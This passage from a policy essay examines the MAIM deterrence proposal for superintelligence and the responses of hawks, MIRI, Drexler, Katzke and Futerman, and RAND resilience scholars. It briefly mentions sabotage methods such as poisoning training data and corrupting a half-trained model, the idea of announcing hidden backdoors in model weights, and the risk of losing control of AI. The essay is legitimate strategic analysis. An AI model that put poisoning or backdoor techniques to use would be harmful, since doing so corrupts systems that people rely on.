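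Hawks could object that China might use its veto over American projects dishonestly. No named hawk appears to have put this objection to the authors in public, so it is inferred from what hawks say elsewhere, and it follows from the Commission's distrust of Beijing. China could call an ordinary American project destabilizing and threaten it until inspectors arrived. The United States would then have to prove the project was harmless to a rival that gained from every month of delay. Because the United States was ahead, most of the projects anyone would want to stop were likely to be American.

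The authors can fairly reply that AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage. If so, Beijing can block American projects whether or not Washington accepts the theory, and Washington can block Chinese ones. A hawk could accept this and still refuse to promise that the United States will stay vulnerable. The disagreement is then about whether the United States could protect its projects at an acceptable cost.

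### Datacenters left open to attack

The claim that a hawk would object to an agreement not to fortify datacenters is also an inference, though an easy one, and the paper itself provides much of the support for the objection.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to become a main source of national power, because a country could use them to do work that people do now. They also urge armed forces to build AI into weapons and command systems. If both happen, the exposed datacenters will be running a good part of the economy and perhaps some of the military, and leaving them open to attack as superintelligence projects would put those other uses at risk too. Inspections would help only if the rival wanted to spare ordinary services, and in a war over Taiwan, China might not. Deterrence scholars at RAND later proposed an alternative based on making the United States harder to hurt, which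 is closer to what many hawks would want.

The authors point to the cost of keeping out a superpower's spies. They also argue that a public leak of a model would be worse than theft by China, because nobody can recall a published model and terrorists are far more likely than governments to use one to make a bioweapon.

One proposed protection against a superpower is inexpensive. Companies could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their models' weights. A thief would then have to worry that running a stolen model might expose its own systems, and the announcement might work even if it were a bluff. Hawks could readily accept this, but it would not protect the data center itself.

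### Giving up a lead

A more widely held objection is that the United States should try to win the AI race, though few of the people who hold it were talking about MAIM. According to Lawfare, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins". Kluth reports in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that Trump thought the United States was narrowly ahead and saw no reason to slow down.

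Transformer describes two fuller versions from 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and energy. Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips. Authoritarian states would then either liberalize in return for a share of the benefits or face a stronger, AI-equipped military. (By September 2026, Kluth notes, Amodei was urging the rivals to slow down together.) If the entente could work, a government that accepted MAIM would be giving up the best available outcome.

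The force of this objection depends on two guesses. Suppose that a hawk scores an American victory at 1, and both a Chinese monopoly and a loss of control at 0. Let *w* be the chance that the United States finishes first and *r* the chance that it then loses control of what it built. The race is worth

*w* × (1 − *r*)

With invented numbers, a hawk who puts the chance of winning the race (*w*) at 0.9 and the risk of losing control of the AI (*r*) at 0.05 values the race at *w*(1 − *r*), or about 0.86, and would refuse a stalemate worth 0.7. If the American lead shrinks until *w* is 0.6, and *r* turns out to be 0.2, the race is worth only 0.48, less than the stalemate. This calculation leaves out the chance that China sabotages the American project, which MAIM's proponents would consider most important. A hawk can therefore reject MAIM without being careless about safety, but only while confident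 about both the lead and control.

Transformer points out that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to concentrate the country's computing power. If Beijing is not racing to build superintelligence, hawks have much less reason either to hurry or to accept MAIM. The United States would gain little from being able to threaten a Chinese sprint, while American laboratories would still face the threat of Chinese sabotage.

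Some of the hawks closest to power did not believe in the danger that MAIM is meant to address. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own chips. To people who think this way, MAIM guards against a weapon that does not exist, and its export controls mean lost sales. In March 2025 Hendrycks had told Frazier and colleagues that he was very optimistic about the new administration's grasp of the geopolitics of AI.

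### The nuclear comparison

Laye found the Cold War analogy "both too antiquated and speculative", partly because he thought strikingly intelligent, general AI was still a few years away. In *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, an essay in the conservative press, Moratto (2026) argues that stability will come only from control "of the continuum", not from a balance of power. The phrase is vague, but he seems to expect one side to keep winning an unending contest, whereas MAIM is supposed to lead to a stalemate.

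People outside the hawkish camp have also criticized the nuclear analogy. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, the defense scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn call it conceptually flawed as a basis for AI policy because AI is a general-purpose technology. They object to controlling AI the way governments control the spread of nuclear weapons, so their criticism applies more to the MAIM paper's proposals for chips than to sabotage. In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons criticizes several uses of the comparison, including the Commission's crash program. Hawks who want a Manhattan Project for AI are therefore in a weak position to object that MAIM borrows from nuclear history.

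Hendrycks relied on the analogy with mutual assured destruction less than the name suggests. He told Frazier and colleagues that the acronym was largely an allusion and that the deeper idea was shared vulnerability. His other example was the power grid, which he thought China could take down without great difficulty but leaves alone because the United States could retaliate in kind. The example supports him only in part, because fear of retaliation protects the grids by discouraging sabotage, whereas MAIM requires each government to believe that the other would carry it out.

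### What hawks could take without the rest

The strategy comes in parts, and a hawk could take several of them without accepting any limit on the United States.

Chip tracking is the easiest part of the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers of advanced chips apply for a license naming the buyer, with notice of every later resale or move. More inspectors would visit datacenters, and sealed cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known points. That is precise enough to identify the country it is in, and the chip could shut itself down if it had crossed the wrong border. Other chips could require new cryptographic permission at intervals to keep working.

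Hawks could also adopt much of the program for protecting model weights, such as stricter background checks on staff and the sharing of government intelligence about hackers. They could build the tools of sabotage that the paper describes in some detail, including ways to poison training data, corrupt a half-trained model, or interfere with the software that handles faulty processors. Hendrycks also wanted American companies to report their models' capabilities to Washington. He imagined officials in the White House Situation Room learning of a big Chinese project without knowing how far American companies had got.

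*Superintelligence Strategy* aims these controls at rogue actors, and Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that their purpose was "not about restricting access to other superpowers". Its precedent for helping a rival with such controls is the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet collapse. Yet its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China. A hawk could adopt all of these controls, use them against China, and cite the paper in support.

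The other two parts change similarly. With enough money, security that stops terrorists would begin to stop Chinese spies too, and China would know less about what American companies were doing. American sabotage tools would lower China's chance of building superintelligence, while better defenses would raise the American chance. The United States would then be pursuing the monopoly strategy with a stronger cyber command. As China's own threat of sabotage weakened, it would have a reason to act on that threat early.

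Mutual vulnerability would remain without American consent, because China could still destroy a large datacenter with a missile. But the proposal would lose everything it added to keep that situation calm, chiefly the agreed ladder of responses and the inspections. A government would still fear sabotage, but it would have no way to show that a project was harmless.

Chip tracking is the only part of the proposal that could still help both camps after hawks adopted it without the rest. Yudkowsky's moratorium also depended on knowing where every processor was, and a system built to keep chips out of China could later help verify a treaty. However, it would cover only chips subject to American licenses, not those China makes itself.

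## How advocates of cooperation received the proposal

Advocates of cooperation shared the authors' fear of a race to superintelligence, but they disagreed with one another about threats of sabotage. A government could use such threats instead of a treaty, to obtain one, or to enforce one. Hendrycks and Khoja hoped that threats would stand in for a treaty for some years and then push governments to negotiate one. Some advocates accepted part of this plan, and others rejected threats as a basis for any agreement.

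### MIRI's seven conditions

David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, published a detailed reply in April 2025, a month after the paper appeared. He credited Hendrycks and colleagues with recognizing that states will not do nothing while a rival builds something that could dominate or destroy them, but he thought MAIM as they described it was unlikely to be effective or stable.

Abecassis reached this verdict by testing MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, which he based partly on the work of the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr. For the red line he used fully automated AI research, an example Hendrycks had recently given.

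| Condition | Abecassis's verdict on MAIM |
|---|---|
| A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because permitted work could bring a state so close that rivals would have almost no time to react |
| The deterring state can monitor the line | Unlikely, because even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Not yet, because the paper does not define the line precisely and research becomes automated by degrees |
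| Its capability is credible | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| Its will is credible | Uncertain for open attacks, which could escalate, though starting with small steps might help |
| The threat outweighs the net gain | Questionable, because a delay is a small cost beside the prospect of world dominance |
| The deterred state responds to costs and benefits | Unclear, because leaders often avoid risk but may gamble out of fear or ambition |

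He considered the red line the most serious problem. MAIM does not clearly meet any of the seven conditions, but a threat can work without fully meeting them all. For decades people doubted that the United States would sacrifice Chicago to defend Hamburg, and the Soviet Union still did not invade West Germany. The conditions are therefore better for showing where MAIM is weak than for predicting that it would fail.

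Abecassis started from the premise that states will not sit idle, but he also asked why neither government had gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage the other's AI projects. He left this question for later research. One possible answer is that neither government yet believed superintelligence was near, which would fit Hendrycks's description of MAIM as a forecast.

### An earlier red line

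Abecassis wanted to keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. Under MAIM, China could build a huge datacenter and train a leading model there, and the United States would act only when AI systems began doing AI research themselves.

This would make violations much easier to detect, because advanced chip plants are few, conspicuous and slow to build. It would also make sabotage more effective. Developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, but a country whose half-built chip plant was destroyed would lose years of work.

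The drawback is that the earlier line forbids much of what MAIM allows. Abecassis wanted to forestall advanced AI altogether and accepted that this would delay some of its benefits.

An early threat is also harder to believe. A president might risk war to stop a swarm of AI systems designing its own successors, but the public would be much less willing to risk one over a factory whose chips might end up running hospital software. Moving the line earlier therefore helps with monitoring but makes the fifth condition, credible will, harder to meet. Abecassis suggests that governments pair threats with inducements, such as a share in the benefits of AI, which might reduce the need to carry the threats out.

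### Force inside a treaty

Seven months later, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues (2025) turned the earlier red line into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The draft replaces a vague red line with numerical limits. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴, so the coalition would ban new runs of that size. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

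The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with a permitted run in about 15 months. Many people who would accept a limit on datacenters would object to a limit on research, which Scher and colleagues call regrettable but necessary.

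Article XII, on "Protective Actions", allows a member state to use force if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to start. The state may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware by military means. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, reviews each case.

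A state that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it then works on superintelligence, the other members may still attack it. Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed UN inspectors. They write that "this deterrence regime is core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and state the threat explicitly because they think clear threats deter better than implied ones. In a blog post the same month, MIRI likened the agreement to a defensive military coalition.

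MIRI sees force mainly as a way to enforce a treaty. The possible attacks are much the same as those on MAIM's escalation ladder, but governments would first agree on what counts as a violation, and inspectors would supply much of the evidence. These arrangements would answer several of Abecassis's objections to MAIM.

The draft treaty is weakest when the suspected violator is the United States or China. Inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of the Executive Council, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own site. A government that had just lost a datacenter to a missile would also find it hard to keep its promise not to retaliate. Two superpowers would back the treaty's threat against a small country, but between themselves they would again rely on mutual deterrence. They would have far better information, though, because each would see the coalition's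 monitoring data and run its own checks.

Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the agreement and that the political will for it does not exist. They propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty in stages.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Barnett and Scher (2025) also assessed a sabotage stand-off without a treaty. They compared four possible futures, one of which, "Threat of Sabotage", closely resembles MAIM. They rated its risk of losing control of AI as medium and its risk of war as high. They rated both risks as high for an American national project and low for an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgments, and the low risk of war under a halt assumes that governments accept it willingly. If they did not, MIRI's later draft treaty would enforce the halt with airstrikes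 if necessary.

Barnett and Scher preferred a sabotage stand-off to an American race but did not regard it as safe. They asked what might turn it into a verified agreement, and suggested sharing AI's benefits and making credible promises of non-aggression. They treated the step from threats to a treaty as an open research question, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expected the threats themselves to do much to bring a treaty about.

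### Giving more states a hand on the switch

Other advocates of cooperation accept MAIM's threats and want to build an institution around them. The most developed of these proposals, multi-sovereign deterrence, is based on the objection that MAIM is mainly an arrangement between great powers. Most countries could suffer from an American or Chinese AI accident but have no means of preventing one.

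Under multi-sovereign deterrence, a new international organization would gather most of the computing power used for advanced AI into a few secure sites far from cities and develop AI there on behalf of its members. Its early structure would be modeled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which in 1952 put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbors under a joint authority with executive power.

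The organization could punish a member that broke the rules by cutting off its access to the best models and, in serious cases, to computing power. The member states would also hold remote off-switches for the datacenters, and a minority of them acting together could trigger the switches. With an illustrative threshold of 30 percent and 40 members, any 12 countries could shut a project down. Requiring a majority would let a powerful country protect its project by recruiting allies, and letting any one state trigger the switches would invite blackmail. States with missiles could still destroy a site as a last resort, for instance if one government had taken control of the organization.

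This design also addresses a kind of competition that MAIM does not. Even if no country is allowed to build superintelligence, governments can still race to hand over their factories, ministries and armies to the AI they already have. A country that insists on human oversight would fall behind one that does not. An organization that controlled the computing power could ease this pressure by giving each member a quota and monitoring how they used it.

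Supporters of this design would use threats both to create the institution and to enforce its rules. European states would start, because they would gain more from a shared project than the leaders in AI would, and because France and Britain have nuclear weapons. They would invite other countries to join and would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, that they might respond if anyone automated AI research outside a cooperative framework. The responses would escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage and, at the extreme, missile strikes. The early announcement is partly meant to shock voters and analysts in Washington and Beijing into taking cooperation seriously.

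A French hint at attacks on American datacenters could easily have the opposite effect, since American officials might conclude that they needed better defenses and voters might resent the interference. The low threshold would also let 12 countries out of 40 switch off a harmless project in a dispute about trade. And the United States would have to put its greatest technological advantage under an authority it did not control, which is much more than MAIM would require. The proposal shows how a mature system of shared off-switches might work, but it explains much less convincingly why the leading powers would join.

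### Objections to coercion

Abecassis found the reasoning behind MAIM circular. To obtain inspections, a state threatens to sabotage a dangerous project, but without inspections it may not know which project is dangerous. Anyone who hopes that threats will lead to a treaty therefore has to explain how threats would produce the first inspections.

The state could escape the circle by threatening something it can already see, such as its rival's power grid or ordinary datacenters. Abecassis regarded this as blackmail that governments have good reason to resist, though he conceded that a state might have no better option short of war. He added that any transparency gained this way would need the closest scrutiny. A government that admits inspectors only to save its power grid has an obvious motive to mislead them.

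Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the strategic effects of advanced AI, wants to press unwilling governments to agree but is wary of using threats. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he argues that advanced AI could make defense strong enough for rival powers to feel secure without dominating one another. Governments may still fail to cooperate because they do not know this is possible, because their armed forces and ministries expect to win or lose, or because they fear that a rival will exploit any concession. Drexler argues that pressure should help governments overcome these obstacles.

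Drexler borrows a distinction between warnings and threats from the economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling. "If you invade us, we will fight back" is a warning, because the speaker would clearly want to fight back if invaded. "If you invade our ally, we will launch nuclear weapons" is a threat, because carrying it out might be ruinous for the speaker, who may therefore not do it. Drexler prefers warnings, which he considers more credible and less provocative. He wants governments to warn of the dangers that a race itself creates, and he notes that threats have "potentially toxic side-effects".

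By this test, MAIM contains both warnings and threats. A government that believed a rival was months from permanent dominance would want to stop the project whether or not it had promised to, so announcing this in advance is close to a warning. A government that says it will attack a power grid unless it is let into a datacenter is clearly making a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues can claim with some justification that MAIM only describes what rivals would do anyway, but that defense does not cover using sabotage to demand inspections, the step that is supposed to lead to a treaty.

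Drexler also observes that some officials in the rival government will already favor cooperation, and that a confrontational stance would be polarizing. A public ultimatum makes those officials appear to be giving in to a foreign power. This is a strong reason to avoid open threats when the aim is a lasting agreement, but it matters less to a government that only wants to stop one dangerous project. Drexler does not rule threats out, since he expects governments to have them available. Firmer opponents of MAIM reject threats because several states would be holding one another's datacenters at risk, and an attack intended to be limited might start a war.

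### The case that the race defeats itself

This pressure may be unnecessary if a race is against every government's own interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that it is, using assumptions taken from the hawks. Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, finished the paper in December 2024, before MAIM was made public. They had in mind the Commission's proposed crash program and similar calls from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei.

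Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race to superintelligence must believe it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They must also believe that governments understand this and act rationally to survive, since otherwise China would not be racing. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should refuse to race, because the winner would have to get past three dangers.

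The first danger is war, for much the same reason that Hendrycks and colleagues later gave for expecting sabotage. Katzke and Futerman add that China might think it could keep the conflict small by using only cyberattacks or conventional missiles. The United States could escape this risk in only a few ways:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry.
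- The United States might keep its project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely.
- China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the American lead, which was supposed to leave time for safety work, would have disappeared.

Good security would not help either. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

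The second danger is loss of control. If AI improved slowly, other countries could catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement. Rapid improvement also gives engineers the least time to develop new methods of control and the most reason to doubt the old ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk must be higher if superintelligence is worth racing for than if it is not, though they do not estimate its size.

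The third danger is a coup in the country that wins. Aschenbrenner and others want the United States to win in order to protect liberal democracy. But the few people in charge of an American superintelligence, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, which would make a coup much easier. This argument should trouble hawks more than the other arguments, because it applies even if the United States avoids war and keeps control of its AI.

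### How much trust restraint requires

Hawks often see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the three dangers turn it into a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

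These numbers show how much trust a government would need. If *c* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*c*, and racing is worth

2*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + *c*

Holding back is better whenever *c* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Even a government that thought its rival had only a one-in-five chance of keeping an agreement would do better to keep it. On these figures, the hawks' distrust of Beijing is not enough to justify a race, and verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

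The result depends heavily on the low value assigned to winning alone. If a hawk thinks that beating a restrained China would be worth 9.5 instead of 2, the necessary trust rises from 11 percent to 67 percent. If victory is worth more than 10, no amount of trust is enough and the hawks' prisoner's dilemma returns. Drexler's illustrative figures also produce this dilemma, since they value dominating a cooperative rival at 100 and mutual cooperation at 95, although he adds that no state would willingly accept the losing position. Katzke and Futerman's case therefore depends on the arguments about war, control and democracy, which are the reason to score victory so low.

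Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational government might race in some circumstances. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

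They do not think this requires threats of force. They cite Yudkowsky's airstrikes as an example of the strong enforcement that some people assume a treaty needs, and reply that once leaders understand the danger, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". They think a treaty would rest on self-interest, and that verification would mainly help to establish trust at the start. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium.

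Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt they could not enforce. Katzke and Futerman's answer works only if each government believes the other shares its view of the dangers. Chinese leaders who heard White House advisers dismiss imminent AGI as a distraction would have little reason to believe that Washington shares theirs.

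## The case for reassurance and resilience instead of threats

Katzke and Futerman expected self-interest to hold both governments back. Some deterrence scholars at RAND, a nonprofit research institution that advises American policymakers, assume that the race will continue and try to keep it from ending in war, but they reject threats of sabotage. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argued that such threats would be hard to believe and could leave both countries ready to attack at the slightest provocation. In 2026, two of these three scholars published alternatives to such threats.

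### Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr, whose work Abecassis drew on for the seven conditions of deterrence, proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate. He therefore plans for a long series of separate dangers. Someone might use AI to invent a lethal pathogen, hackers might use AI to attack critical infrastructure, or an AI system might cause serious harm on its own. He thinks few of the deliberate attacks would come from another great power, and wrecking China's datacenters would do little to prevent the rest.

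Mazarr treats sabotage as the answer *Superintelligence Strategy* gives to all the dangers of superintelligence. This is a little unfair, because the paper relies on chip controls and the protection of model weights to deal with terrorists. But it gives much less attention to how a society would cope after someone had misused AI, which is the central question of Mazarr's four-part plan.

The first alternative to threats is restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would each formally promise not to attack the other's AI progress, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of such attacks. Washington could adopt the promise as official doctrine and be open about its military posture. It would also limit its use of new AI capabilities so that Beijing did not conclude that the United States meant to subjugate it. The two governments could work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists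 who use AI to make biological weapons.

Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but offers such promises as a base for building more confidence. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) points to a small precedent, the November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Promising to leave a rival's project alone is much harder for a government that thinks the project will soon make that government's weapons useless. Sabotage can also be secret, so a government could break the promise without anyone being able to prove it.

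The second element is intelligence and awareness. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere, including which capabilities are advancing fastest. He also wants a system for reporting misuse and loss of control, and better ways to identify attackers. He expects this intelligence to become more important than reporting on foreign armed forces.

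The third recommendation is continued investment, so that the United States does not fall decisively behind. Mazarr thinks that is very unlikely, but a country that feared falling behind might take desperate measures. The investment would cover the use of AI throughout the economy as well as the models themselves. But both countries would be following this advice. If each wants a small lead for safety, each will see the other's lead as its own deficit, and both will speed up.

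The last and most important element is resilience, which *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Mazarr wants to protect the AI industry so that no single attack can disable it. The United States would hide or disperse parts of the industry, harden likely targets, actively defend them against missiles and hackers, and build in spare capacity. He also wants to make society as a whole more resilient through much stronger computer security, better protection for critical infrastructure, public training, disaster recovery plans, and practice in running essential services when some systems have failed. He includes work on keeping AI systems under control as well.

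RAND's own exercises suggest that this would take a lot of work. *Infinite Potential* covers seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players took the part of American policymakers. In the scenario, China used people's fears about jobs and safety to stir up anger about AI, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence quickly enough to respond, and found serious gaps in coordination between federal and state governments. A scripted game cannot show how likely such a campaign is, but it suggests that the second and fourth elements depend on each other, since a government cannot retaliate without knowing who attacked it.

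Mazarr emphasizes retaliation because he wants an equivalent of the secure second strike. He writes that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In his view, the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could attack first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be constantly ready to attack first. Under Resilient Equilibrium, the victim of an AI-assisted attack would keep the means to respond, and the attacker would know it. He concedes that the Cold War superpowers sometimes tried to escape mutual vulnerability, for instance by exploring weapons suited to a first strike.

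### The Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, give similar advice from a different starting point. They think an all-out race is dangerous mainly because governments expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that expects this has reason both to race and to attack a rival that might finish first.

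The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant having forces that could survive it, so that a president did not have to respond at once. In RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026), Karl Mueller compared the road to AGI with the shift from the 1950s, when Americans feared a surprise attack that would disarm them, to the late 1960s, when both superpowers had a secure second strike. Crises became less intense because leaders had more choices. David Frelinger, who began his career at RAND as a nuclear analyst, said that "time is an asset" and that the system had become more forgiving of mistakes.

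Frelinger and Mueller compare the AI competition to shooting the rapids. In a regatta the crew can concentrate on speed, but on an unmapped river it also has to keep the boat upright. Mueller thinks governments have only a limited ability to steer AI progress or see where it is heading. The aim of Rideout is therefore to avoid disaster, above all a ruinous war with China, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller say it is not a strategy for winning the race or restricting its pace.

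They recommend two kinds of preparation. The first is to make the American AI ecosystem (the companies, datacenters, staff and suppliers that produce the technology) harder to disrupt, so that China would gain less from a first strike. The second is to build the capacity to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. If China reached AGI first and used it to design, say, a better drone swarm, the United States would already have people and money in place to find a defense. Being second would then be uncomfortable but survivable, and neither country would have so strong a reason to rush to AGI.

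The cost of Rideout is harder to establish. According to an anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller call it a "relatively low-cost strategy" and propose two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The blogger doubts that the cost would be low, because hardening, dispersal and spare capacity would use money, chips and engineers that companies could otherwise put into better models. That objection is reasonable. Rideout may well be cheap compared with a war or a Manhattan Project, but private companies own most of the datacenters, and a company that pays for a backup site will fall behind one that does not. The government would have to pay for much of this protection or require it by law.

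Rideout also has a strategic drawback, because a government that adopts it gives up trying to control whether a rival builds AGI and accepts that the rival may build it first.

### Hardened or exposed

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their datacenters, so that every project stays open to sabotage. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want to make the same projects more resilient. Each group thinks its approach kept the Cold War stable, and each is partly right, because under mutual assured destruction the superpowers protected their retaliatory weapons and left their cities exposed. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat a datacenter like a city, which has to stay vulnerable so that its owner shows restraint, while Mazarr treats the AI industry more like a submarine fleet, which has to survive so that nobody is tempted to strike first.

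The nuclear comparison cannot settle this question, because a datacenter is a valuable civilian asset that could also be where a country develops the weapons that defeat its rival.

The inequality from Cold War theory makes the choice clearer. Hardening discourages sabotage by making it less likely to succeed, but it also makes a sprint more likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese sabotage would stop an exposed American project eight times in ten but a hardened one only three times in ten, and that the project would succeed if sabotage didn't stop it. Suppose also that Washington values finishing first at 100 and puts the expected harm of a sprint, from accidents and Chinese hostility, at 50.

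| American project | Chance of success | Value of finishing first | Expected gain | Worth a cost of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 20% | 100 | 20 | No |
| Hardened | 70% | 100 | 70 | Yes |
| Hardened, but China can cope with being second | 70% | 40 | 28 | No |

The first two rows show why the MAIM authors worry about hardening: it turns a sprint from a bad bet into a good one. The RAND scholars hope for the third row, where China's resilience leaves Washington little to gain from sprinting even though its project is safe. Their plans therefore require both countries to be able to tolerate coming second. If superintelligence would let its first owner overwhelm any rival, however well prepared, hardening leaves everyone in the second row, where sprinting is a good bet.

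The two groups also disagree about how a frightened government would interpret a rival's hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja see hardening as a sign of hostile intent and expect "an opaque, heavily hardened race" to cause panic. Mazarr expects a country that feels safe to be calmer and its rival to be less tempted to attack. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja, and suggests that Beijing might take American hardening as preparation for a bid for monopoly.

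Some kinds of protection would alarm a rival government more than others. Companies already guard datacenters against thieves and fires, so better locks and backup power would alarm nobody. Burying a large training site would be more alarming, because it would be so slow and expensive that an ordinary business would have no reason to do it. Hiding a site is the most alarming, and it also works against Mazarr's second element. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese projects while concealing parts of its own, but if China did the same, both would know less. His plan would be easier to reconcile with reassurance if it kept the spare capacity and the active defenses but dropped the concealment.

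Governments might try to compromise by protecting the datacenters that run ordinary services and leaving the largest training sites exposed. This would address the worry that an exposed AI industry would leave the rest of the economy open to attack. However, protected datacenters built to serve hospitals and banks could also run the automated researchers needed for an intelligence recursion.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game in which players decide whether a government should attack a rival's AI industry, while researchers watch how the players' beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. RAND has so far offered only initial observations and hypotheses from the early plays, so the claim that resilience would calm a crisis is still based mostly on the nuclear analogy.

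### What each camp would get

Hawks would like much of this, because the United States would keep investing, protect its datacenters and give no foreign government a veto over its projects. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can even be a way to win, because countries compete over the net benefits of AI, meaning the gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles recurring accidents well could overtake the one that built the best systems first, and even a modest advantage in resilience could compound over time. Hawks like David Sacks, who define victory as the spread of American technology, could accept this argument without believing in superintelligence. Those who want the United States to reach superintelligence first, as the Commission did, would find Rideout too modest.

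These plans would give advocates of cooperation promises not to attack, an exchange of reassurances and joint work against terrorism. Unlike MAIM, they would not require governments to spend years preparing to sabotage each other's computers. But they would offer very little to people whose main fear is losing control of AI. Disaster drills and spare power stations are useless against the kind of system Yudkowsky fears. Research on controlling AI is only one item in Mazarr's program, and neither plan would slow AI companies down while that research caught up.

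Neither camp therefore gets a way to stop a country determined to race ahead. A promise not to attack a project does not oblige anyone to refrain from building it, and RAND's own researchers doubt that countries will refrain by themselves. In one model of the race, RAND found that incentives will favor faster development until governments design ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks.

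RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models what it would take for rival governments to keep an agreement on AGI. In the model, each government first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it chooses to comply with the agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheater would suffer too, but it does not deter a government that just wants to be first. Only detection deters such a government, and detection depends on domestic supervision, because a government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying.

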